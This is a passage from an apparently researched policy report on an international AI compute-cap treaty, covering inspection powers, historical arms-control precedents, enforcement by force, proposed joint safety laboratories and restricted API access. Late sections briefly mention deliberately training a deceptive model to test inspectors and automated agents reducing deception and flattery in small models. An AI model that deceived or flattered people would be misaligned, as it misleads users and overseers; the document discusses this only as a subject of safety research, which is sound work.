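If the council voted at once, inspectors would be inside about a week after the rival's first request, with half the run still to go, but the treaty sets no deadline for that vote. A group of 10,000 H100s would finish the run in three days, before the accused state had to explain itself. The rival can ask for an inspection straight away, and it probably should because time is so short.

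Two of the treaty's definitions make violations easier to prove. A cluster of more than 16 H100s outside a declared facility is a violation in itself, so inspectors need not show what the chips were doing. The treaty also presumes that any unauthorised development above its limits aims at superintelligence, so the council need not argue about intent. These rules help most against large sites, because an operator can erase records in minutes and move 16 H100s in a van, but cannot remove 10,000 chips in a day while officials are searching vehicles.

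ISIA would need good leads because challenge inspections would be limited to 20 a year. Parshall estimates that finding small hidden sites by random visits could take tens of thousands of inspections a year. A council majority could raise the limit, but realistically not by that much.

### Where a powerful state could stop the process

No state has a veto in ISIA's council. If all 15 members voted, eight could send inspectors into the United States or China over that country's objections. But the inspected state must approve the members of the inspection team, so it could delay the inspection by rejecting one inspector after another. To address this, the treaty has ISIA keep lists of inspectors whom the parties have approved in advance.

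A large state could also withhold its dues. On the UN's current scale, the United States and China together pay about 42% of the budget. Under the November agreement they would pay all of it, and each would have to agree to the amount.

A more serious problem with the November agreement is that its council must approve challenge inspections by consensus. Read literally, this lets China veto an inspection of a Chinese factory and the United States veto an inspection of an American one. Scher and colleagues rely instead on each country's own efforts to verify the other. American and Chinese inspectors must both approve every training run above 10²² FLOP in writing, at the site, before it starts. This is strong protection against cheating in a declared data centre, where either side can refuse a run, but it doesn't help with a hidden factory. The rival's intelligence agencies might find the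 factory, but they would have no right to enter it.

How much this matters depends on what the accused state would do if it lost a vote. A government determined to keep inspectors out could turn them away under either draft. Doing so would breach the September treaty, and other members could punish it. A veto would be lawful under the November agreement, and the other country's main recourse would be to leave.

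Under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987, Soviet inspectors lived beside an American missile plant in Utah, and American inspectors lived beside a Soviet one at Votkinsk. States have therefore accepted resident inspectors from a rival at sensitive sites. But no outside body could rule on accusations that a party had violated the treaty. The United States withdrew in 2019, citing Russian violations, and the treaty collapsed.

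Governments can also put pressure on the head of an inspectorate. In 2002 the United States led a successful campaign to remove José Bustani, the first head of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), before his term ended. ISIA's council would need a two-thirds majority to dismiss its Director-General. Under the November agreement, neither country could dismiss the Director-General alone, but either could refuse to renew the term after four years, so a director who hoped to stay would have to avoid angering either government.

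### The nuclear precedent

The IAEA has about 2,500 staff and a regular budget of a little over €400 million a year, more than a third of which pays for inspections and related work. Its inspectors make around 3,000 visits a year to check nuclear material. A 35-member board decides whether a state has broken its obligations. No board member has a veto, but the board can't impose sanctions that bind every country. It must turn to the UN Security Council for those, and five states there can veto them.

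The NPT, which the press release uses as a comparison, requires inspections only in states without nuclear weapons. The five nuclear powers it recognises, including the United States and China, choose which civilian facilities to offer for inspection and exclude their weapons programmes. The AI commission's hardest job, by contrast, would be to inspect those two countries, including their militaries.

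Inspectors who look only where a state invites them can miss a secret weapons programme, as happened in Iraq. In the 1980s the IAEA regularly visited Iraq's Tuwaitha nuclear centre and confirmed that all the declared material was there. Meanwhile, Iraqi scientists were trying to enrich uranium for a bomb in other buildings at Tuwaitha and in secret facilities elsewhere. After Iraq lost the 1991 Gulf War, the Security Council gave inspectors the right to go anywhere, and they soon uncovered the programme.

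In 1997 the IAEA's board approved the Additional Protocol. States that accept it must declare far more of their nuclear activities. They must also let inspectors visit more locations, usually with 24 hours' notice, and take swabs that can reveal traces of uranium. More than 140 states have brought it into force, but it is voluntary, and Iran stopped applying it in 2021.

Miotti's treaty also starts with self-reporting, but it requires a procedure that can detect undeclared facilities. Both MIRI drafts include the right to inspect undeclared sites from the outset. These provisions avoid Iraq's loophole on paper, but a state can still refuse an inspection. In 1993 the IAEA demanded a special inspection of two sites in North Korea, which refused and announced that it would leave the NPT. It tested its first nuclear bomb in 2006.

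The IAEA has also been slow. An Iranian opposition group exposed secret nuclear sites in Iran in August 2002. The IAEA's board found Iran in breach in September 2005, and the Security Council first imposed sanctions in December 2006. A four-year response may be tolerable when a country needs many years to build a bomb, but it would come too late to stop a training run that lasts two weeks.

### Chemical and biological weapons

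The OPCW has about 500 staff and a budget of roughly €80 million to enforce the Chemical Weapons Convention, which has 193 parties. The OPCW is a better precedent in one respect, because the convention does not exempt great powers. Its inspectors watched Russia and the United States destroy their declared stockpiles. Russia finished in 2017 and the United States in 2023.

Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, any party can demand a challenge inspection anywhere on another's territory. The OPCW's 41-member council can stop one only if three-quarters of its members vote against it within 12 hours. Under MIRI's September treaty, a challenge inspection would instead need majority approval. A powerful state would find it much harder to block an inspection under the chemical rule, which a compute treaty could copy. The weakness of the chemical procedure is that inspectors may have to wait up to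 108 hours after arriving in the country before entering the site.

In the convention's first 28 years, however, no state demanded a challenge inspection. Britain did not demand one even after accusing Russia in 2018 of poisoning a former spy in Salisbury with a banned nerve agent. A state that makes a challenge invites retaliation and may have to reveal secret sources, and a search that finds nothing helps the accused. If the United States and China behaved the same way, the AI commission's strongest power would go unused.

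MIRI's treaty reduces the need for governments to make accusations by letting ISIA's own analysts bring a case to the council. A fixed number of short-notice visits each year would also help, since a routine visit would not amount to an accusation.

The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, has no inspectors. A state that suspects another can complain to the Security Council, where the accused may hold a veto. The Soviet Union, which held one, helped sponsor the convention and then secretly ran the largest biological weapons programme in history, with tens of thousands of staff. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 64 people, and Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. Western governments learned how big the programme was only after one of its senior scientists, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected in 1989.

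Diplomats later spent six years negotiating an inspection system for the convention. The United States rejected it in 2001, arguing that it would not catch cheats and would expose commercial and military secrets. AI companies and defence ministries would raise the same objections. As a compute cap falls, inspecting AI sites also becomes more like inspecting biological facilities than nuclear ones, because the suspect sites get smaller and their equipment has many legal uses.

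### After a confirmed violation

International bodies can impose few punishments themselves. In 2021 the OPCW's members suspended Syria's voting rights for using and hiding chemical weapons, years after the attacks. ISIA's council could do somewhat more. It could order a state to give up chips, a fitting penalty because it removes the means of repeating the offence. But the state would have to hand the chips over, and other governments would have to impose any sanctions the council called for.

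MIRI's September treaty allows Protective Actions against a state that ignores all this, including cyber sabotage, seizure of chips and military strikes on AI hardware. The state taking action must have credible evidence and must normally try trade restrictions, asset freezes, visa bans and an appeal to the Security Council first. It must publish its reasons and its conditions for stopping, limit harm to civilians wherever practical, and not use the action to take territory or overthrow a government. The November agreement keeps the same last resort. MIRI's 2026 summary describes narrow, targeted operations against facilities developing superintelligence if other methods fail.

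Under the September treaty, a single state could decide to attack. The council would review the attack only afterwards, and could treat it as a violation if it was unjustified. The legal basis is also doubtful. MIRI appeals to Article 51 of the UN Charter, which protects self-defence "if an armed attack occurs". Lawyers disagree about whether that covers an attack that has not started, and a training run hardly resembles an armed attack. The Charter takes precedence over other treaties, so if it forbids a strike, another treaty can't authorise it.

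Parties would promise not to retaliate against a lawful Protective Action. A nuclear-armed government that had just lost a data centre to foreign missiles might not keep that promise, especially if it believed the evidence was false. In March 2003 the IAEA reported no evidence that Iraq had revived its nuclear programme. The United States and its allies invaded that month anyway, citing hidden weapons of mass destruction. They found no stockpiles, but a review after the invasion would have come too late to prevent it.

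False alarms make this danger worse. Suppose one data centre in 1,000 is breaking the cap, and a test detects 95% of real violations but also flags 1% of innocent sites. It will flag about ten innocent data centres along with the guilty one, so the chance that any given alarm is real is

0.95 / (0.95 + 9.99) ≈ 9%

No government should bomb a site over a 9% chance of a violation. Inspecting the site before responding to an alarm would settle most of these cases, so a reliable right of entry is one of the best protections against war.

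Force can also destroy the inspection system it is meant to support. On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's board declared Iran in breach of its obligations. Israel attacked Iranian nuclear sites the next day, and the United States followed nine days later. Iran then suspended cooperation with the IAEA, and inspectors lost track of the country's most highly enriched uranium. A strike on one data centre could similarly end inspectors' access to every other one in the country.

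The treaty could reduce these risks by requiring a council vote before any use of force. MIRI presumably left this out for speed, since a vote gives the violator time to finish or to copy the model elsewhere. That is a real drawback, but the September council can decide by majority within a day when it has to.

### Too little time and too few inspectors

A state that openly defied the treaty could move even faster than one that cheated in secret. If it expelled its inspectors and kept 100,000 H100s, it could complete a run of 10²⁶ FLOP, a hundred times the cap, in about 29 days. Scher and colleagues recognise that leaving AI chips in existence makes this "breakout time" short. If the parties scrapped the chips and the factories that make them, a violator might need a decade or more to rebuild. Scher and colleagues decided against that so that people could keep using existing AI, and they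 hope that strong verification and the will to enforce the rules will be enough.

The commission's most useful powers are those that take effect before a training run finishes. ISIA could order a pause if its tests during training showed that a model had worrying abilities. Chips would have to stay switched off wherever inspectors could not verify their use. The treaty also suggests placing every large cluster within 12 hours' travel of an airport with international flights.

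No draft estimates how many people all of this would take, but a rough calculation gives the scale. If the parties gathered the world's roughly 20 million frontier AI chips into sites of 10,000, there would be 2,000 sites. Staffing one post around the clock takes about five employees, so keeping two inspectors on duty at each site would require 20,000 people. The IAEA, by comparison, has around 300 inspectors. With 100,000 chips at each site, the number would drop to 2,000, which helps explain why ISIA would have the power to order parties to concentrate their chips in fewer places. Remote sensors would reduce it further once they were reliable.

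Reviewing training runs would add to the work. At the prices Heim and Koessler used, a run of 10²² FLOP costs only about $7,000, so universities and small companies might propose thousands a year. Each proposal to ISIA would have to include all the training code, and staff would need access to the data. Under MIRI's September draft treaty, a run may start if ISIA has not responded within 30 days, unless the agency asks for more time. An overworked office would therefore either let some runs start without review or keep postponing them. Under MIRI's November draft agreement, no run may start without written approval, so a shortage of inspectors would hold up harmless research.

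The inspectors would also need a rare skill, because they would have to read the code and recognise a forbidden method. A footnote to MIRI's September treaty cites a 2025 interview with David Luan, then head of Amazon's AGI laboratory, who estimated that he would trust fewer than 150 people with a huge amount of compute to develop a frontier model. Checking a run is easier than designing one, so more people could work as inspectors, but AI companies pay people with these skills far more than an international agency could.

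A research ban would free some AI researchers to work as inspectors. After the Cold War, the United States and others funded the International Science and Technology Center, which paid former Soviet weapons scientists to do civilian work. An AI commission could go further and hire the researchers whose projects the treaty had closed. They would know how a developer might cheat, but they would also have friends, and perhaps shares, in the companies they inspected, so the commission would need strict rules on conflicts of interest.

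### Could the commission abuse its powers?

A body that can read companies' code, track researchers and stop projects could use those powers for purposes other than safety. Spying is the most obvious danger. In the 1990s, American intelligence agencies used UN weapons inspections in Iraq to eavesdrop on the Iraqi military. ISIA would keep information about declared runs to itself unless it found a violation. The November agreement gives less protection, since its technical body would share such information with the American and Chinese governments.

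Developers in other countries would be most at risk under that arrangement. If France joined, a French company could not start a training run above 10²² FLOP until inspectors from both the United States and China had approved it in writing. Either country could withhold approval to protect its own industry, because the training article does not limit the reasons for refusing. The September treaty would at least let a party appeal to the Director-General or the council against excessive delay.

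Scher and colleagues give the same reply to this objection as to the one about research bans, which is that the present course is more dangerous. They argue that a private company will probably build the first superintelligence, and that perhaps one to ten people could then control it. They add that many of the powers already exist, since the US government conducts extensive surveillance, controls exports of sensitive technology and inspects nuclear facilities.

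The reply gives a reason to accept some new powers but does not settle who should check them. In ISIA, the same council would approve an inspection, judge the evidence and choose the penalty. The *Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges*, a 2024 proposal by Duncan Cass-Beggs and others, instead suggests a council for political decisions, a scientific commission for advice, an agency to monitor compliance, and a separate mechanism to settle disputes. An independent tribunal could order the return of seized chips or overrule a biased refusal. It would need emergency procedures, because a slow appeal would give a violator time to complete the violation. A government could accept Scher and colleagues' whole argument about concentrated power and still insist on such a tribunal before letting foreign inspectors read its companies' code.

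## What would a joint safety laboratory do, and does CERN's example fit it?

A compute cap and a commission to enforce it could hold back AI development, but neither would help anyone build a more capable model safely. The open letter proposes a joint laboratory for that work, modelled on CERN, where European states share physics machines that none of them could afford alone. Whether CERN's example fits depends on what the laboratory would do, and people who call for a "CERN for AI" disagree about that. The Simon Institute in Geneva counted 14 prominent proposals and three existing projects that use the name, according to a discussion of *A CERN for AI is a distraction*, a 2026 forum post that opposes the idea.

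### Three designs under one name

The most modest design is a laboratory that studies models other people have built. According to an essay from the London think tank Chatham House, it would need its own data centres, secure funding, and privileged access to companies' leading models and training data. It could then produce things that companies have little reason to fund, such as benchmarks of model reliability, tools for auditors, and data for detecting harmful biases.

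A more ambitious laboratory would also build models above the limit that binds everyone else. TAISC's Joint AI Safety Laboratory would do this while researching alignment, the problem of making AI systems reliably do what people intend. MAGIC, the consortium that Hausenloy and colleagues propose, would begin with models at about GPT-4's level and look for designs that researchers can understand and whose abilities have known bounds. It would slowly build more capable models only after it had matched existing ones with a provably safe design. If it could not prove safety, it would stop and wait for a breakthrough. *Taking control* also gives MAGIC a "kill switch", with regular drills to measure how long it takes to halt a training run or withdraw a model from use.

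Miles Brundage, formerly OpenAI's head of policy research, wants a laboratory that would build much more. In *My recent lecture at Berkeley*, he proposes that a growing coalition of companies and countries design secure chips together, agree on a safety plan, and then scale AI "well beyond human levels of intelligence".

The name can also mean a general-purpose public research centre to advance AI. Gary Marcus proposed one in 2017, arguing in the *New York Times* that the field was stuck and that an international project could, for example, teach machines to read medical research. European governments mostly use the name this way, and they also want the centre to help them catch up with the United States and China.

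*Urging an International AI Treaty*, the letter its team posted online, calls the laboratory "a cooperative platform for safe AI development and safety research". The word "development" could include building models, but the letter doesn't say whether they could exceed the cap. Its wording allows a laboratory that only studies models or one that builds them, but not a centre whose main purpose is to make AI more capable. Bilge's work on TAISC suggests that he wanted a laboratory that builds models. The other signatories agreed only to the vaguer wording, and the press release on PRNewswire mentions pooling resources for safety but not development.

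### Should the laboratory be exempt from the cap?

One critic of Miotti's treaty considers any exemption from the compute cap a very bad idea. If the cap is low enough that exceeding it is certainly safe, states will want to exceed it for their own important projects. If it is high enough that exceeding it might be dangerous, the same danger applies to the laboratory, because having an international body build an uncontrollable system does not make it controllable. The critic adds that people can accept a rule with no exceptions, but will resent one that lets a privileged group build what others may not.

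The best reply is that the danger depends on how people build a model as well as on how large it is. Suppose that each attempt to train a model of a certain size has a 2% chance of causing a disaster. If ten competing developers each make an independent attempt, the chance of at least one disaster is

1 − 0.98¹⁰ ≈ 18%

A single laboratory would face only the 2%. With no rival to beat, it could also spend an extra year on testing, which might bring the figure down to 0.5%.

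This arithmetic doesn't apply if every attempt would fail for the same reason. If no existing method can control a system of that size, the chance of disaster is close to 100% whether one careful builder tries or ten careless ones do. The exemption therefore makes sense only for models that are safe only if built carefully, and only if someone can identify them in advance.

Under MAGIC, the laboratory must have positive evidence of safety before it takes each step. But Scholefield and colleagues report that nobody yet knows how to design valid, reliable and comprehensive tests of AI models, and that the UK's AI Security Institute has said its tests cannot certify a system as safe. A laboratory that applied the rule honestly might stay at the level of existing models for many years. Supporters of a cap should be content with that, but the exemption would then be of little use. The laboratory's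 staff would also be tempted to accept weaker evidence, because their careers and budgets would depend on building something. Another body should therefore decide whether the evidence is sufficient, as in the *Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges*, which separates the joint laboratory from the council that takes political decisions.

TAISC answers part of the objection by setting a compute ceiling for the laboratory as well. Companies have since trained several models that are probably above that ceiling and sold access to them without a catastrophe. The laboratory's work would therefore not at first be obviously more dangerous than what companies already do, though better methods would make the same amount of compute riskier each year. The other half of the critic's argument is much stronger against TAISC, because governments would have to take work that their own companies already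 do profitably and give it to an international body.

MIRI's September treaty has no exempt laboratory. *Article IV* (If Anyone Builds It) would let the treaty's agency authorise specific activities above the usual limits by a two-thirds vote of its Executive Council, or ten of the 15 members if all vote. *Article III* (If Anyone Builds It) would also let the agency accept voluntary contributions for research on alignment and interpretability (the study of what happens inside a model). Approving one project at a time is safer than granting a standing right to build, because each project has to convince the doubters. But researchers could not count on finishing a ten-year programme.

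### CERN's rules and CERN's budget

Twelve European states signed CERN's convention in 1953, and the organisation began in 1954. Chatham House counted 23 members in 2024, and Estonia and Slovenia have since joined. Each member sends two delegates to the governing council, one for its government and one for its scientists, but has only one vote.

| | CERN | A joint AI laboratory |
|---|---|---|
| Members | 25 states, all in Europe except Israel | Would need the United States and China, which are not members of CERN |
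| Contributions | In proportion to national income | On the same formula, the United States and China would pay over 40% if every country joined |
| Voting | One vote each, with a simple majority for most decisions | The largest payers could easily lose |
| Results | The convention requires CERN to make them generally available | Some would be too dangerous to publish |
| Military work | The convention rules it out | Most capable general models have military uses |
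| Most valuable asset | A 27-kilometre accelerator | Files that fit on a few disks |

CERN's voting rule stops any one member from taking control, and Chatham House suggests it as a template. The rule works partly because no member's security depends on the outcome. The United States and China would be unlikely to pay two-fifths of the bill for a laboratory that built the world's most capable AI if they had only two of more than a hundred votes.

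Politics has also affected CERN. Its council suspended Russia's observer status in March 2022, after the invasion of Ukraine, and CERN ended its cooperation agreement with Russia in 2024. CERN's research could continue without Russia, but an AI treaty would be in serious trouble if its laboratory had to expel China.

CERN's members contribute about $1.5 billion a year. At the price Heim and Koessler used, about $7 million for 10²⁵ FLOP, Grok 4's training compute would have cost around $350 million, so CERN's income could pay for four such runs a year. But the final run is only a small part of the cost of a leading model. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on R&D computing in 2024, most of it on experiments and other work besides the final training of released models. Spending has since grown a great deal, and at the start of 2026 the four largest American technology companies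 planned to invest more than $600 billion that year, mainly in data centres for AI.

The most detailed European proposal, *CERN for AI*, would also need far more money than CERN. The report, by Juijn, Pataki and colleagues for a Brussels think tank, estimates that competitive computing power would cost €30–35 billion over three years, about eight times CERN's income over the same period.

A laboratory would need this much only if companies were free to keep scaling. At the same price, the computation for a run at TAISC's ceiling of 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP would cost about $18 million, and CERN's income would cover more than 80 such runs a year. The joint laboratory is therefore affordable if the cap works, but without the cap it would have to outspend the world's richest companies to keep up with them.

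### What Europe has built so far

European Commission President Ursula von der Leyen told a Paris summit in February 2025 that she had launched the idea of a CERN for AI. The plan she announced would put €50 billion of EU money into AI. *EU to invest €50B to 'supercharge' innovation in artificial intelligence* (2025), published by Science|Business, presented this as fulfilling an earlier promise. *The European Commission is playing with words*, a later opinion piece in the same outlet, argues that the Commission's projects fall far short of a CERN for AI.

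By late 2026 Europe had several projects instead of one laboratory:

- **A joint laboratory.** France, Germany and the Commission planned a non-profit European Frontier AI Initiative. Thirty leading researchers had backed it by January, when its launch was due in late March, according to Bertuzzi (2026), in *Europe's planned pioneering AI lab attracts backing of 30 researchers*. European countries have since agreed to set up a European Future AI Lab with companies, as Telecompaper's *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research lab* reports. It will have over €1 billion to start with and should open in the second quarter of 2027.
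- **A public competition.** The Commission and EuroHPC JU (2026), which runs Europe's shared supercomputers, offered to support one project to train a frontier model. The winner gets up to 2.5% of those supercomputers' capacity for a year, according to FCT's *Comissão Europeia lança Frontier AI Grand Challenge*. In June the Commission chose a group led by the Italian company Domyn.
- **Large data centres.** In July the EU invited bids for seven "gigafactories" for training AI, as reported in Euronews' *EU opens call for seven 'gigafactories' to train next-generation AI technologies* (2026).
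- **New companies.** Next Frontier AI, a programme led by Germany's agency for breakthrough innovation, aims to create three more frontier laboratories.

These projects are meant to make Europe less dependent on American and Chinese suppliers. They would add developers to the race that the treaty is supposed to end, and one of them would probably break a low cap. Domyn's group will build a model with more than 400 billion parameters and release it openly, as The Brussels Times' *EU unveils plan for multilingual AI dominance through open-source innovation* describes. Large models often use only a fraction of their parameters for each token. If this one used a tenth and trained on 10 trillion tokens, it would take

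6 × (4 × 10¹⁰) × 10¹³ = 2.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP

which is more than twice what Miotti and MIRI would allow.

*A CERN for AI is a distraction* argues that a new European laboratory would stay two or three generations behind the leaders and do little for safety. It suggests that a pause in which DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI merged into one project would help, but expects the companies' heads to be too proud to agree. One of them, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, has at least shown interest. At Davos in January 2026, an interviewer asked him whether he would support a pause if every other company agreed. He replied, "I think so," and described his old dream that developers would "collaborate, you know, in a scientific way" as they approached human-level AI (*Hassabis on the future of AI*, 2026). The condition in the question matters more than his answer, because no company has to act on a pledge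 that depends on all the others.

### Secrets, salaries and a site

CERN publishes its results because nobody can build a weapon or a profitable product from the mass of a Higgs boson. MAGIC would instead guard its research closely. Hausenloy and colleagues describe a building cut off from the internet, with biometric locks, patrols and video surveillance. Scientists would work in separate groups that knew little of one another's research. They would be subject to "lifestyle monitoring", could go to prison for leaks, and could not take similar jobs after leaving.

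Hausenloy and colleagues cite the Manhattan Project, which employed about 130,000 people to build the first atomic bombs, as evidence that such secrecy can last. The project stayed secret from the public, but the physicist Klaus Fuchs and other spies passed the design to the Soviet Union, whose first bomb, in 1949, was close to a copy. Soviet engineers still needed years to produce plutonium, whereas someone who stole an AI model would have the finished product. At two bytes per parameter, a model with a trillion parameters takes up two terabytes and would fit on a portable drive. The thief would need far fewer chips to run it than the laboratory had needed to train it.

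Another difficulty is that the states most likely to steal an international laboratory's models would be among its members. Excluding their citizens would reduce the risk of theft but leave those states with no direct way to tell what the laboratory was doing. Hausenloy and colleagues recognise this conflict and suggest that many countries join the moratorium while only a few selected researchers do the most sensitive work. A country with nobody inside would have to trust its rivals' citizens, which is hard to ask of governments whose distrust made a treaty necessary.

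Recruiting on public pay would be easier under a working compute cap than it is today. CERN can do it because no company runs a rival collider, whereas Meta reportedly offered some AI researchers packages worth over $100 million in 2025. Fifteen such packages would use up CERN's annual income. But companies pay these sums because a few people can help them beat rivals to the best model, and a working cap would give them much less reason to. Some researchers might also prefer public work. Holger Hoos, a computer scientist quoted by Chatham House, expects the laboratory to be a "beacon" for talent from all over the world.

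Hausenloy and colleagues suggest Singapore as a host because it is stable, technically skilled and on good terms with both the United States and China. But any host country could seize the machines, and a small one might not be able to resist pressure from a large neighbour. The members could encrypt the models and divide the keys among several governments, so that the host could not run a stolen copy alone. Hausenloy and colleagues also consider spreading the work over a network of fewer than ten laboratories. This would allow more approaches to safety, but each added site would be another target for theft.

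### ITER, the other precedent

ITER, an experimental fusion reactor under construction in southern France, is closer to the proposed laboratory than CERN is in its membership. Its seven partners are the United States, China, Russia, the EU, Japan, India and South Korea. All seven stayed in after Russia invaded Ukraine, so rival powers can keep working together on a large technical project during a serious crisis.

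In most other ways ITER is a warning. The partners signed the agreement in 2006, expecting to spend about €5 billion on construction and to switch the reactor on in 2016. In 2024 ITER's managers postponed the start of research to 2034, and the expected cost is now more than €20 billion. Each partner wanted work for its own industry, so factories around the world made parts that workers then had to assemble in France. Some parts of the reactor vessel didn't fit properly, and cracks appeared in cooling pipes.

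An AI laboratory could avoid the worst of these engineering problems because it would buy standard chips and servers. Chatham House notes that their modular design should let it expand much faster than a physics project. CERN's largest collider took a decade to build. The political problems would be harder to avoid. The partners in ITER were deadlocked for about a year and a half over whether to build it in France or Japan. Japan gave way in 2005 in exchange for a fifth of the staff positions, about twice its share of the cost, and the right to nominate the project's head. If AI methods became ten times more efficient each year, developers could reach the same ability with about a thirtieth of the compute after a delay of that length, and the laboratory's research plan would be out of date by the time it opened.

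### Can safety research avoid making AI more capable?

A laboratory that studied only safety would be easier to defend than one that built stronger models, but the same discovery often makes models both safer and stronger. In 2017 researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind published a method for training AI systems on people's judgements of their behaviour, intending to make the systems follow human wishes. The method later helped turn language models that only continued a text into ChatGPT, which people would pay for, and so brought far more money into the race to build stronger models.

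Hausenloy and colleagues admit that MAGIC's own programme carries this danger. MAGIC might find a way to get the same ability from smaller models, which would be easier to understand, but anyone who learned the method could use it to make the largest models much more capable. Hausenloy and colleagues therefore want MAGIC to vet its research before sharing it, even with scientists from member states.

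MIRI's proposed limits on research would rule out much of the work MAGIC is meant to do. Article VIII of *If Anyone Builds It* covers research into kinds of AI other than machine learning, so work on a new type of AI that was easier to understand could count as restricted research, even if its inventors cared only about safety.

Researchers can test whether a finished model deceives its users, or trace which of its internal parts produce an answer, without making it more capable. A new training method is much more likely to add capability. The laboratory could therefore publish tests and studies of a model's internal parts quickly, and send training methods to reviewers outside the project. It would still publish some methods that turn out to add capability and delay some that are harmless, because the value of a method often becomes clear only after someone else has improved it.

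### What it could add to the existing institutes

Companies already employ safety researchers, and several governments have institutes that test models, so a new laboratory needs a clearer purpose than adding to this work. Wright warns in *CERN to CERN for AI mechanism mapping* that the CERN comparison can give people a false sense that they already know how to design a suitable institution.

Access to models may be the best reason for a joint laboratory. Some tests require a model's weights and the ability to train it further, and Scholefield and colleagues report that national institutes may get this only for models from their own country. Even large economies have to wait for more limited access. The EU obtained access to Anthropic's most powerful model in September 2026, after a three-month delay (Euronews, *The EU got access to Anthropic's most powerful model, three months later*, 2026).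 A laboratory backed by a treaty could require every company to provide its models on the same terms, and could compare faults across them. Companies would worry that their models might leak. To limit the risk, the laboratory could send researchers to work on the companies' premises, which would also address Chatham House's concern that safety researchers learn less when they are far from the people building the models.

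The laboratory could also run experiments that no company has a commercial reason to pay for. It might train the same model 20 times with different safety methods, or deliberately train a deceptive model to see whether inspectors could tell. Much of this work would fit under even a low compute cap. But the laboratory could not study dangers that appear only in larger models unless it had an exemption from the cap or access to models that already exist.

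AI agents may change how many people the laboratory would need. In August 2026 Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues reported in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* that agents at Anthropic had reduced ten faults, including deception and flattery, in small open models. The agents' best methods beat ideas from 28 experienced researchers. Each fault came with a score, so the agents could try many remedies and keep the ones that worked.

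### A joint American and Chinese laboratory

All the designs so far assume that states want to slow down. Simon Goldstein, a philosopher, and Peter Salib, a law professor, propose a laboratory for two states that don't. *The Case for a Joint U.S.-China AI Lab* (2025) argues that a race is dangerous even before anyone wins it, because a country that is falling behind may attack while it still can. Goldstein and Salib also think a halt is unrealistic, because a government that gives up advanced AI also gives up the cures, inventions and wealth it might bring, whereas one that gives up nuclear weapons can spend the money on schools and hospitals.

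The proposal relies on AI models costing almost nothing to copy. If the leading country always gave the other its best model, neither could get ahead. A promise to share would not be credible, since either country could hand over an inferior model and keep a better one. So the American and Chinese governments would merge leading laboratories from both countries, perhaps OpenAI and DeepSeek, and give the joint laboratory the best researchers and the most computing power in the world. As long as nobody else had a better model, each country would know that it had the best one. The laboratory would train one base model and adapt it into an American version and a Chinese version. The countries would also split the chips for running the models roughly equally, because a model is of little use to a country that can run only a few copies.

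The weak point is that either country's military could take the shared model, train it further in secret, and end up ahead of the laboratory by whatever it had added. Sharing would make the lead smaller, but each side would still need to know that the other was not doing this, which brings back the problem of finding hidden chips. A cap would help by limiting how far either country could legally go by itself.

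Agreeing on the equal division of chips would be just as hard. American companies own most of the frontier AI chips that Epoch AI could trace. An even split would require the United States to give China access to roughly seven million of them, after years of export controls meant to prevent such access.

Goldstein and Salib believe that a joint laboratory would take more care over safety, because neither the United States nor China would fear falling behind. That is plausible if the two countries are far ahead of everyone else. If private companies could still compete, the laboratory would have to develop models as fast as they did to remain the best, and would face the same pressure to take less care. The two governments could remove that pressure by capping everyone else's compute, but the rest of the world would then depend on whatever models the two governments decided to release.

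## Would access to limited models through an API reduce racing?

A joint laboratory would offer little to a country that mainly wants to use AI. The open letter's safe APIs are meant for such countries. If a state or company can use good models, it has less reason to build its own and join the race.

Most businesses already rent access to AI models instead of building their own. Anthropic has more than 300,000 business customers, according to Fortune (2026), and almost all of them do so because building a model would cost far more. But few of them could have built a frontier model, so their choice is weak evidence about what a government would do.

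### How a host can limit a model

Because the model's weights stay on the host's machines, the host has five main ways to limit what users get:

- Model choice: the host can offer a weaker model, or pass certain requests to one.
- Filters: separate programs check requests and answers, and block those on dangerous subjects.
- User checks: customers have to show who they are and why they need a particular ability.
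- Usage caps: the host limits how many answers a customer can get, or how long the model works on each.
- Withdrawal: the host can close one account or switch the model off for everyone.

Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* describes a service that combines several of these controls. Fable 5.2, released in November 2026, is the company's most capable model for general use. If its filters flag a cybersecurity question, an older model, Opus 4.8, usually answers instead. Opus 5 answers flagged biology questions. Anthropic normally keeps customers' data for 30 days to look for misuse. Security teams and life scientists can apply for Mythos 5.2, the same underlying model with fewer restrictions.

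The letter's signatories proposed limiting the model itself, whereas Anthropic puts filters around a model that it thinks could help someone carry out major cyberattacks or build biological weapons.

The letter also leaves open who would run the APIs. AI companies already have the machines and the customers, but each has to obey its home government. The joint laboratory would be a more neutral host if states gave it enough chips to serve the world. A compute cap would set a rough limit on the models, since nobody could offer a new one trained above the cap. Any finer limit would depend on tests, and someone other than the host should judge the results. A company would want a high limit so that it could sell more, while a government might want a low one for its rivals.

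### When access is better than building

Invented numbers can illustrate the incentive. Suppose that building its own model would bring a state benefits worth 100 at a cost of 40, for a net gain of 60. Using a foreign model through an API would bring 70% of the benefits, but the host might cut the state off and leave it with nothing.

| Situation | Value of access | Value of building | Better choice |
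|---|---|---|---|
| 10% chance of being cut off | 0.9 × 70 = 63 | 100 − 40 = 60 | Access |
| 30% chance | 0.7 × 70 = 49 | 60 | Building |
| 10% chance, and owning a model adds 20 in military value | 63 | 60 + 20 = 80 | Building |
| 10% chance, and a cut-off also does 40 of damage | 63 − 0.1 × 40 = 59 | 60 | Building, narrowly |
| Two independent hosts, each with a 30% chance | (1 − 0.3²) × 70 ≈ 64 | 60 | Access |

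With a single host and no other complications, access is better if 70 × (1 − p) > 60, where p is the chance of being cut off. Supply therefore has to be dependable, with p below one in seven, or about 14%. A cut-off could also do damage if hospitals and companies had come to rely on the model, and a country has more to lose as the API becomes more useful.

A second host would help a lot, but only if no single cause could stop both. Two American companies would not meet that condition, because the US government could order both to stop.

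Making access more reliable would not reduce racing where owning a model has strategic value in itself. Even if the host could never cut the state off, access would be worth 70 and building 80. An API is also poorly suited to secret work because the host can read the requests, and few governments would send their war plans to a foreign company. API access would therefore reduce racing most among states that want AI for medicine, administration and business, and least among the military powers whose race most worries the treaty's supporters.

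A state can also use a foreign model while building its own, although the example assumes that it has to choose. In July 2026, European governments demanded access to American models while developing their own AI for defence, according to *US control of frontier AI looms over NATO summit* (Stanciuc, 2026).

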